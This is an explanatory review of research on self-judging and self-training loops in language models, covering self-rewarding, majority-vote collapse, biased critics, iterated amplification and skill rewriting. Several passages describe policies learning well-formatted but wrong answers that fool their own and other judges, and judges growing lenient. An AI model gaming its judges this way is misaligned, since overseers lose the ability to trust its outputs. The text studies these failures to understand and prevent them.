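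Mei and colleagues trained a model to work without its critic. They collected successful runs in which Qwen3.5-9B had received criticism from Qwen3.8-27B, then removed the criticism and rewrote its diagnoses as the smaller model's own reasoning. After training on these rewritten runs, the smaller model solved 38.9% of programming tasks from projects it hadn't trained on, up from 28.7%. Training it on the larger model's successful runs instead gave a similar 39.5%, but cut its Terminal-Bench score from 23.6% to 7.9%. After training on the rewritten runs, that score was 25.8%. Both datasets contained only successful runs, so the gain on programming tasks could have come from imitating good work as much as from learning to find mistakes.

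## Models trained on their own judgments

A model that judges its own answers tends to approve its own mistakes, and training can then strengthen the false beliefs behind them, which affects both its next answers and its next verdicts. A frozen earlier copy of the model gives steadier verdicts, but it starts with the same false beliefs as the policy.

In majority voting, one of the simplest kinds of self-reward, the model answers a question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. Suppose 12 of its 16 answers make the same mistake and the other 4 are right. The 12 wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the right ones get 0, so the mistake becomes more common. Once all 16 answers contain it, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from that question.

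In the earlier experiments, policies tolerated random flips of all the rewards in many groups, because the correct rewards outweighed the flipped ones. When a self-rewarding model misjudges a question, it makes the same error every time, so there are no correct rewards for that question to outweigh the wrong ones.

### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version of this loop. Llama 2 70B was first fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of 5. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The updated model then answered and scored the next batch of prompts. Only two of the paper's three iterations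 trained the model on its own scores, because the first was the initial fine-tuning.

| Iteration | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates came from GPT-4's judgments, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the longer answers may explain part of the gain. In a small blind test, members of the team also preferred the later models' answers. The models improved little at mathematics and reasoning. The rise in agreement with human rankings doesn't show that the model judged its own answers fairly, because people wrote the answers in that test.

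*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role so that the model's judging was trained too. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote answers, scored them, and acted as a "meta-judge" that compared two of its own judgments of the same answer and picked the better one. To stop answers from growing longer, the researchers chose the shortest of the top-scoring answers as the winner of each pair. After four rounds, the win rate had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, while average length hardly changed. Self-rewarding training with the same length control reached 35.5%.

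However, the judge became more lenient. Its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds, even though the answers all came from the original model and so hadn't improved. The likely cause is that the judge was trained on the meta-judge's choices between pairs of judgments. The meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, so the judge learned to give higher scores.

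At first, this leniency raised the scores of all answers by roughly the same amount, and the judge's agreement with GPT-4 about which answers were better rose slightly. But as the judge's scores neared the top of the scale, they began to bunch together there. It even began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole numbers. The researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds.

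Other early loops soon stopped improving. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of a self-judging baseline built on Llama 3 8B fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in the third round. The experiment reused the same prompts in every round, which may have contributed to the fall.

### Measuring noise, coupling and skew

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separated three properties of self-rewards that might explain such failures. Let r be the reward that an answer receives, r* its true reward, and r_self the reward it would get from its own policy's answers alone. Averaging over the answers to a question,

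noise = average of |r − r*|

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r_self|

The third measure, skew, compares under-reward with over-reward:

skew = FN/FP − p/(1 − p)

FN is the total by which rewards fall short of the true rewards, FP is the total by which they exceed them, and p is the share of right answers. If the error rate were the same for right and wrong answers, FN/FP would equal p/(1 − p) and the skew would be zero. A negative skew means the rewards tend to be too lenient.

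Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly every time. On the other half, it gives the right answer 25% of the time and the same wrong answer 75% of the time. Majority voting makes no errors on the first half and gets every reward wrong on the second, so the noise is 0.5. The coupling is 1 because the reward comes entirely from the policy's own answers. Overall, 62.5% of answers are right, so evenly spread errors would give a ratio of under-rewards to over-rewards of 1.67. The actual ratio is 0.125/0.375, or 0.33, and the skew is −1.33. If training then removes the right answers from the second half, accuracy falls to 50% and every error is an over-reward.

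To find out which property causes the damage, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic with the true rewards, then added known kinds of error. They flipped rewards at random to control the noise, flipped the rewards for right and wrong answers at different rates to control the skew, and copied the policy's own predictions into the rewards to control the coupling.

More noise slowed training, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused a collapse. At a fixed noise level, final accuracy rose as errors shifted from over-reward to under-reward. Under-reward weakens the reinforcement of right answers, while over-reward gives wrong answers a positive advantage. Stronger coupling helped on questions where the policy's most common answer was right and hurt on questions where it was wrong.

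Ordinary self-rewarding methods had the same problems without planted errors. Noise in the rewards built up during training and shifted towards over-reward. When the model judged its answers instead of voting on them, coupling was lower overall but could still be high on wrong answers.

Another experiment used the true answers to correct some of the errors in a majority-vote reward while the model trained.

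| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting half of the false positives helped more than correcting every false negative. This may be because majority voting rewards the most common answer even when it's wrong. In that case, correcting the false positives gives every answer to the question a reward of 0, so the group is tied and doesn't affect the policy. Correcting only the false negatives gives the right answer a reward of 1, but the popular wrong answer still gets 1 too.

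The 96.0% also slightly exceeds the 93.2% the same model reached in a separate run with true rewards. The lack of rewards on misjudged questions therefore did the model very little harm. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) similarly found that excluding wrong majority-vote labels stabilised training. Without that step, the labels became steadily less accurate before performance collapsed. Both experiments identify the problem, but they needed the true answers, so they don't offer a way to train without labels.

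### Pooling the votes of several models

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), which replaces the single policy with a group of policies. They start out identical but train on different questions, so their errors gradually diverge. Their pooled answers determine the reward. When the group is confident, an answer's reward depends mainly on whether it matches the group's most common answer. When the group is less confident, the reward depends more on the share of answers that agree with it, so a plausible minority answer still earns some reward. The method also trains on fewer copies of the most common answer when confidence is low. At the end, it merges the policies into one model.

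The table shows the average share of correct attempts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the six mathematics tests and for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic.

| Source of reward | Six mathematics tests | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 57.4% |
| Best earlier method without labels | 35.3% | 60.4% |
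| RLER with two policies | 37.5% | 69.2% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 93.2% |

On the mathematics tests, RLER did nearly as well as training on true answers. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B can also improve with random rewards, so its gains are weak evidence that a reward is good. Random rewards didn't improve the model on the new arithmetic problems, and there RLER closed only about a quarter of the gap between the best earlier method and training on true answers. Using four policies raised RLER's score to 71.5%.

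Most of the improvement came from pooling votes across policies. On the arithmetic task, majority voting across the group scored 67.6%, about ten points more than voting by a single policy, and the confidence weighting and selection added another four points. Self-reward also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Given 16 attempts, the untrained model found the right answer at least once on 89.2% of problems. That share fell to 60.2% after majority-vote training and 75.8% after RLER with four policies, while training on true answers raised it to 95.5%.

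### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Pooling works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether other judges would also accept a self-judging policy's mistakes. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems in a terse format with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained with DPO to favour answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected.

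On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, acceptance didn't inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

The next table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted before and after this training, in the run with the smallest effect on the panel.

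| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy had trained only on its own judgments, yet models from other companies also judged its new wrong answers correct. The wrong answers that passed had become shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain why they passed. They looked well structured but contained faulty arithmetic.

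The size of the effect depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, the difference between the pass rate and accuracy is

gap = (1 − a) × false positive rate − a × false negative rate

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, where a is the policy's accuracy. At 20.9% accuracy, the limit is 79 points, and the measured gap was close to that at 73.5. When the policy reasoned step by step and was right about 84% of the time, the gap was under 9 points. The terse format therefore made the problem look worse than it would be for a policy that already answers most questions correctly. Even a weak policy didn't always show the effect. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance became inflated in only three of five runs.

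### Stricter scoring and independent solving

Making the judge stricter only means that an answer must look more convincing to pass, and the policy can respond by writing more convincing wrong answers. Panels have the same weakness. Zhou proves that if every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, then so is any panel whose voting rule never counts an extra approval against an answer. This weakness appeared in training against the unanimous panel, whose acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. A separate 14B judge that had no part in the reward went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

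Strict wording can also change how readily a judge accepts answers without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Llama-3.1-8B judged computer programs under a strict prompt, it accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the faulty ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the faulty ones. Youden's index was about 0.10 under the strict prompt and 0.05 under the balanced one, so the judge could barely tell correct programs from faulty ones under either prompt.

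Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. On a sample of 128 mathematics problems, this cut the false positive rate to 0.012, whereas telling the judge to recompute the problem and reject when unsure had left it at 0.719. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases, so hiding it wasn't necessary.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it arrives at the same wrong answer. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when judging, so its limit was 0.07. Its false positive rate under the recompute instruction was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so its supposed recalculation must have depended on the answer it was shown. More persuasive wording can raise a plausibility score, but it can't change an answer that the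 judge works out independently.

The judge in this experiment solved 93% of the problems, and the policy solved 20%. If both had the same ability and the same false beliefs, checking answers against the judge's own solution would resemble majority voting, and coupling would return. Zhou notes that the method relies on the judge and the policy making largely independent errors. It also requires answers that can be matched exactly. When used as a training reward, the method kept the false positive rate at zero in the main experiment, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

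The judge must also be able to solve the problem. In a test on programming problems, each judge picked a favourite from 16 candidate programs. Having the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap between the pass rate and the true success rate from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B. But it increased the gap from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong.

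### The link between solving and judging

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this link into a formula. They assume that a judge without the correct answer works out its own solution and approves any answer that matches it. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c. It then approves a right answer with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, it approves a given wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Its Youden's index is

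J = c − (1 − c)/(k − 1) = (ck − 1)/(k − 1)

J is positive only if c is greater than 1/k, which means the judge must do better than guessing. On a question with four options, a judge that is right 25% of the time has a J of 0, and one that is right 60% of the time has a J of 0.47. When answers are free text, two independent mistakes rarely match, so J is close to c.

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy is worse at catching them. If the judge is right with probability c and approves a wrong answer with probability ρ, then J = c − ρ. A judge that is right 60% of the time but approves 60% of the policy's wrong answers has a J of 0. Shared mistakes raise ρ, so a model can be good at solving problems and still be poor at judging its own answers.

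Chen and colleagues tested the formula by having Claude Sonnet judge another model's answers. They measured how often Sonnet scored a right answer above a wrong one. Chance is 50%, and the formula's upper limit is (1 + J)/2. Sonnet solved 26.7% of the research mathematics questions, which had five options, and ranked 48.9% of pairs correctly, no better than chance. It solved 56.7% of the factual questions and ranked 73.5% of pairs correctly, below the predicted limit of 78.3%. Four judges from other developers also did much better on the factual questions than on the mathematics.

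One of the five main comparisons exceeded the formula's limit. Claude Haiku ranked 79.4% of pairs correctly on graduate science questions, where the limit was 69.4%. That comparison paired right and wrong answers from different questions, so a judge could score well by recognising easy questions. Seeing the candidate's reasoning may also have helped Haiku solve questions it couldn't solve alone.

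Published test scores can overstate the ability that matters here. Sonnet correctly answered 84.0% of the science questions it finished, but its score was only 62.6% when unfinished questions counted as failures.

In a small follow-up experiment, judges controlled a loop that revised an agent's written instructions. Judges that did not rank clearly better than chance accepted a third of the harmful revisions in one task and half in the other. A judge that did rank clearly better than chance accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the helpful ones, and the resulting agent did no better than one whose revisions were accepted at random. With two or three runs per setting, the experiment is better evidence of which errors a judge makes than of final performance.

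### When judging is easier than answering

The formula doesn't apply where a judge can check an answer without solving the whole problem, for example by testing its units or one step of a proof. A model may then recognise a right answer that it rarely produces. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines this *generation-verification gap* by having the model produce several answers and choose one. The gap is positive if the chosen answer is right more often than a single attempt.

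Majority voting can create such a gap without any real checking. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. A vote over many attempts almost always picks the right answer, so rewarding the winning answer can raise accuracy from 40% towards 100%. But if the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the same reward drives accuracy to zero. If training treated each question separately, final accuracy would therefore equal the share of questions whose most common answer was right at the start.

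*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers all strengthen its initial preferences in this way. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without correct answers.) In the experiments, every such method first improved the model and then made it worse. When the decline began depended more on the starting model than on the training settings. Training on small sets of problems was an exception and avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

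*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the difference to the way reinforcing an answer to one problem also changes the answers to others. With enough problems, these effects combine into a collapse. The number of problems needed falls roughly with the square of the strength of these effects. Models that started out confident never collapsed, even when trained for much longer. The theory's predictions from the starting model were right no more often than predicting a collapse every time.

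Checking answers can overcome the limits of voting, but only for some models and tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found almost no positive gap between judging and producing answers in small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, whereas medium and large models always had one when they reasoned step by step before judging. With some checking methods, the gap relative to the model's room for improvement grew with pre-training computation. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test that found no gap on factual questions, and another study in which models were better at producing answers than at judging them. It also describes a theory that repeated self-improvement brings the two abilities together, leaving less to gain in each round. A study by He and colleagues reports sustained improvement when a model checked its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving, though they call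 this evidence preliminary.

For open-ended tasks, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains its judge on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, rather than by the judge's own scores. One model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, and a second, the Solver, attempts them. The judge, a separate model, scores the attempts and then trains on the ranked pairs. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the Solver's direct attempt.

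These labels were imperfect, and one kind became less reliable over time while the other became more reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 88% of comparisons in the first round, but that share later fell to about 66%. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round on.

Qwen3-4B-Base improved through all ten rounds, while two earlier methods peaked after the second round. Its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. When Chu and colleagues froze the judge, the scores levelled off after about three rounds, at 52.7 on checkable tasks and 16.4 on open-ended ones.

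The frozen judge therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths on open-ended ones. It was also an existing reward model from a different model family, so it was less likely than a self-judging policy to share the Solver's mistakes. J-Zero is good evidence that training the judge can extend improvement, but weaker evidence that a model can do all of its own judging.

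## Bias passed on through filtering, retraining and distillation

In iterated filtering and distillation, a critic can shape later models without rewarding them, by selecting which of one model's answers the next model learns to imitate. Its bias can reach the next model only through this selection, but over enough generations the selection can determine how the final model behaves.

Models repeatedly retrained on their own unfiltered output tend to get worse and lose variety, which researchers call *model collapse*. Developers therefore use a critic to remove the worst outputs. This can stop the decline, but it also brings the critic's errors into the training loop.

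### Retraining moves the model towards the critic's belief

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out the long-run result for linear regression. Here the model is a list of numbers, θ, that predicts an outcome y from inputs x. The true relationship is

y = xᵀθ* + noise

The critic has its own belief about θ*, with a centre θ_c and a radius r. It accepts a data point if

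|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. The critic only answers yes or no. The radius sets how strict it is, and the distance from θ_c to θ* is its bias.

Developers fit the first model to real data. Each later model trains only on the previous model's outputs that the critic accepts. On average, these lie closer to the critic's centre than the unfiltered outputs do. Suppose θ is a single number whose true value is 0, the critic's centre is −0.3, and the model's outputs scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the critic accepts everything between −2.3 and 1.7, the accepted outputs average 0.59. If it accepts only outputs between −1.3 and 0.7, they average 0.05.

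Yi and colleagues prove that this pull never stops. For some constant ρ between 0 and 1, the expected squared distance from the critic's centre after k rounds satisfies

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/n_j

The sum runs over rounds j = 0 to k − 1, where p is the number of parameters, σ is the size of the noise, and n_j is the number of accepted samples per direction in round j. The first term is what remains of the starting distance, and it shrinks by the same factor every round. The second term is sampling noise. If the number of accepted samples keeps growing, this noise fades and the model converges to θ_c, whether or not θ_c is correct.

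The table follows the single-number example without noise, assuming that each round removes a fixed fraction of the distance to −0.3. A contraction of 0.6 means that 60% of the distance remains after each round. The last column shows a stricter critic that leaves only 30%.

| Round | Model | Error | Distance from critic's centre | Model with the stricter critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
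| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.29 |
| 6 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.30 |
| 10 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.01 | −0.30 |

The error shrinks for three rounds, then grows towards 0.30. A developer who relied on the critic would not notice the error growing, because the model moves closer to the critic's centre in every round. The stricter critic moves the model past the truth sooner, but the final value is the same because it depends on the critic's bias and not on its selectivity.

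A biased critic can still improve a weak model, as it did in this example by reducing the error from 1 to 0.30. But it can also damage a good model. If the model had started with an error of 0.1, the same critic would have tripled it.

Strictness is harmless in this theory only if it applies equally on both sides of the centre. A critic that is strict about high values and lenient about low ones has, in effect, a different centre, like the arithmetic checker described earlier that accepted only overestimates. A stricter critic also needs more candidates to fill each round, because the theorem's sample sizes refer to accepted samples. A critic that accepts everything doesn't move the model toward any centre. More data can then keep errors from accumulating, but nothing moves the model closer to the truth.

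### Tests on digits and news summaries

In a 60-round simulation of the regression, the critic's centre was at a distance of 1 from the truth. The model converged to the critic's centre, as predicted, and did so faster when the radius was smaller.

Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. A second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, served as the critic and kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic for each digit. After 40 rounds of filtering and retraining, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. Without a filter, the images degraded badly. Critics trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and with the weakest critic, image quality stopped improving early or declined.

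The critic in this experiment also rejected too many unusual digits. A disproportionate share of these were variants that were hard for the generator to draw, and losing them limited the variety of later generations. Yi and colleagues give this as one reason for the plateau, along with the small starting set.

SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, summarised the news articles in its training set, and a filter kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Over 15 rounds of retraining with this filter, scores on new articles rose and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining gave no clear gain.

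Outside the simulation, the evidence supports the early gain and the plateau better than the later drift towards a wrong answer. The summary filter compared summaries with the human references using the same word-overlap measure as the test, so this critic had no bias to pass on. The image experiment varied how much the critic had learned, which changes its accuracy without biasing it in a chosen direction. Regression also has a single true answer, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for natural language.

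### Small preferences in the learner

In the regression, the critic is the only source of bias because the model, unlike a language model, has no preferences of its own. Much older research explains what happens to a language model's preferences.

Cognitive scientists study *iterated learning*, in which each person learns from examples and then produces the examples for the next person. Chazelle and Wang's *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) traces the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it in 1932 to expose hidden biases. According to the paper, after enough steps learners are taught only what they already know.

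The Bayesian version makes this precise. A learner has a *prior*, P₀(h), which is how probable it considers each hypothesis h before it sees any examples d. Afterwards its belief is

P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × P₀(h)

Suppose the prior favours short answers over long ones by 55 to 45. If each learner samples a hypothesis in proportion to its probability, the chain eventually reproduces the prior, and learners choose short answers in 55% of generations. If each learner instead picks the most probable hypothesis, it chooses short answers whenever the examples are ambiguous, which can turn a slight preference into a much stronger one.

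Ren, Guo and colleagues applied the second version to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They prove that, under that version's assumptions, belief concentrates on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. A filter affects this result only by ruling out hypotheses, so the chain settles on a peak among those that remain.

In one test, models guessed which objects switch on a light, and each generation learned from the previous generation's examples. The researchers named one object "screen" and hinted in the instructions that screens should be off. With five of the six versions of this hint, the models became certain that the screen was off when the examples gave little evidence. In another test, models invented acronyms. Ten of the twenty words in the starting pool were common, and after repeated rounds of imitation, 96% were. When a filter passed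 on only uncommon words, the share of common words stayed at 50%.

In a third test, Ren and colleagues changed the critic in a real training loop. Llama 2 7B wrote several answers to each prompt, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and the best and worst became a training pair. Answers grew much longer than with ordinary training on human feedback. When the researchers instructed the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. A stronger instruction to prefer brevity made the answers less helpful.

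These results complicate the claim that a model converges to its critic's belief. Yi's critic pulls the model towards a particular belief, while Ren's only removes options, and the model's prior determines the choice among the rest. Real critics probably do some of both. If so, the harsher the filter, the more the outcome depends on the critic's habits rather than the model's own.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), a study of iterated learning through fine-tuning, each generation receives 50,000 text passages from the one before, far more than in human experiments. This larger amount of data slows the growth of bias but does not prevent it.

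### Loops in which users do the selecting

Users can act as a filter too, because a model that serves some people badly will receive fewer of their questions. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this with news articles in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles, then trained the next version on continuations it wrote. The share of left-leaning articles among the prompts fell each generation, as if those readers were leaving. To separate the effect of this shift from the effect of training on model-written text, the researchers also ran the loop with real articles in the same changing proportions.

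| Training data | Method | Right-leaning continuations, start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Fine-tune the latest model | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Real | Fine-tune the latest model | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Model-written | Restart from the base model | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Real | Restart from the base model | 55.9% | 60.9% |

When each model was trained from the previous one, the changing mix of articles accounted for about a quarter of the increase in bias, and the model's own writing accounted for the rest. When each generation was trained from the base model instead, the increase was smaller, and the mix accounted for more than half of it. Training from the latest model therefore seems to add to the bias, because the bias carries over through both the weights and the data. Keeping the older data in the training set slowed the increase but did not stop it.

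A different kind of bias, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems, narrowed over the generations, but only as overall accuracy fell. A developer who tracked only the gap would have seen this as progress.

An earlier study, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), supports this finding. GPT-2's continuations leaned further right with each generation, even when countermeasures prevented model collapse. A loop can therefore produce fluent, varied output while its bias grows. Neither study used an AI judge in its basic loop, so both show how retraining changes a preference but not how much a biased critic would add to that change.

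### Amplification and distillation

In the loops described so far, the teacher's only advantage over the model it trains is the filter. Paul Christiano proposed a scheme, usually called *iterated distillation and amplification*, in which the teacher should be better than the model every time. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents a version for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

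A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. This is the amplification step. In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the person then works with copies of the new model on harder questions. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the loop as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

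where A[n] is the model after n rounds and H is the human, who takes part in every round.

Errors may accumulate from one round to the next. Suppose that every question splits into five parts, the model gets 2% of the parts wrong, and one wrong part spoils the whole answer. About 10% of the answers are then wrong. If the next model copies this error rate and its answers become the parts of harder questions, about 40% of the answers to those questions are wrong. If a person catches and fixes four in five wrong answers each round, the rate stays near 2%. If the person is more lenient and catches only half, the rate rises to 5% after one round and 11% after two.

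This illustration treats errors as independent. A mistake that all the copies share would be harder to catch, because their answers would agree. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* notes that distillation itself may add small errors. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano invited criticism of the scheme and listed ways it might fail, including that amplification may magnify some kinds of error that nobody can easily control and may not preserve a model's willingness to accept correction. These are arguments about a proposal, and the experiments in the rest of this section don't test them.

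### Agents that rewrite and retire their own skills

Lessons can also pass between rounds as text. Many agents load *skills*, short documents that explain how to do a type of task, and some agents write, revise and delete their own. The model's weights stay the same, but the text carries over to later tasks, unlike the drafts in self-refinement.

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested skill rewriting without a critic. Six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, each rewrote expert-written skills 30 times. They had instructions to find problems and improve the text, but received no tasks, results or verdicts. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

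Every agent did worse. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as without a skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models achieved without a skill.

What the models lost depended on their priors. Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without the expert's text, then checked which parts of the original survived the rewriting. The models kept 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of their own versions, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the lost items that appeared in none recovered most of the lost pass rate on SkillsBench, about twice as much as restoring the others. This is strong evidence that drift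 toward the priors caused much of the drop in pass rate, and it matches the prediction of iterated learning without a filter.

A critic meant to delete bad skills may never delete any if it is too lenient. *The Blind Curator* (2026) studied agents that retire skills after watching them fail. Retirement still worked when the judge made random errors in both directions, but when the judge passed too many failures, it stopped working beyond a sharp threshold, and no amount of extra data could restore it.

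A simplified rule shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose the system deletes any skill that appears to fail in more than 30% of its uses, and a bad skill actually fails in 60%.

| Judge's errors | Apparent failure rate, bad skill | Apparent failure rate, good skill (really 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% |
| Flips 20% of verdicts either way | 56% | 26% |
| Passes 40% of failures | 36% | 6% |
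| Passes 60% of failures | 24% | 4% |
| Fails 30% of successes | 72% | 37% |

The bad skill survives once the judge passes more than half of its failures. More data would only make the 24% figure more precise. A harsh judge removes the good skill along with the bad one.

Both errors can do harm. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that skills pile up when nothing removes them based on their results, which makes it harder for the agent to retrieve the right one. It also found that deleting skills too early hurt performance.

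The damage from a lenient judge may not show up in overall scores. In *The Blind Curator*, the quality of the agent's work fell only where the judge's errors also left the system short of new skills. Elsewhere, quality held steady even though the bad skills stayed in the library.

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) compared language-model judges with randomised experiments for deciding which of an agent's self-written notes to keep. Across four settings, the average success rate was 33.9% when a judge alone made the decision and 48.3% with the experiments, though the judge did better in one setting. The results show that relying on a judge can lower the success rate, but not how much of the gap came from leniency rather than other errors.

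### Creature words in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, explains the best-documented case from a deployed product, in which OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit built up slowly over several models, without a drop in any test score or a jump in any training measure.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for both words to be included in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the level did not seem alarming at the time.

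After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI does not say whether a language model gave these scores or how large the difference was.

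The individual scores may have been reasonable, since a goblin metaphor is playful and the reward was for playfulness. The fault is visible only when the same metaphor appears in thousands of conversations, and a critic that scores one answer at a time can't detect that repetition.

The habit also appeared without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The words were much rarer without the instructions, so a similar proportional rise added far fewer mentions per response.

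OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread the habit further. The reward favours a playful style, and some rewarded answers contain a creature word, so the word appears in more of the model's outputs. Developers reuse some of these outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

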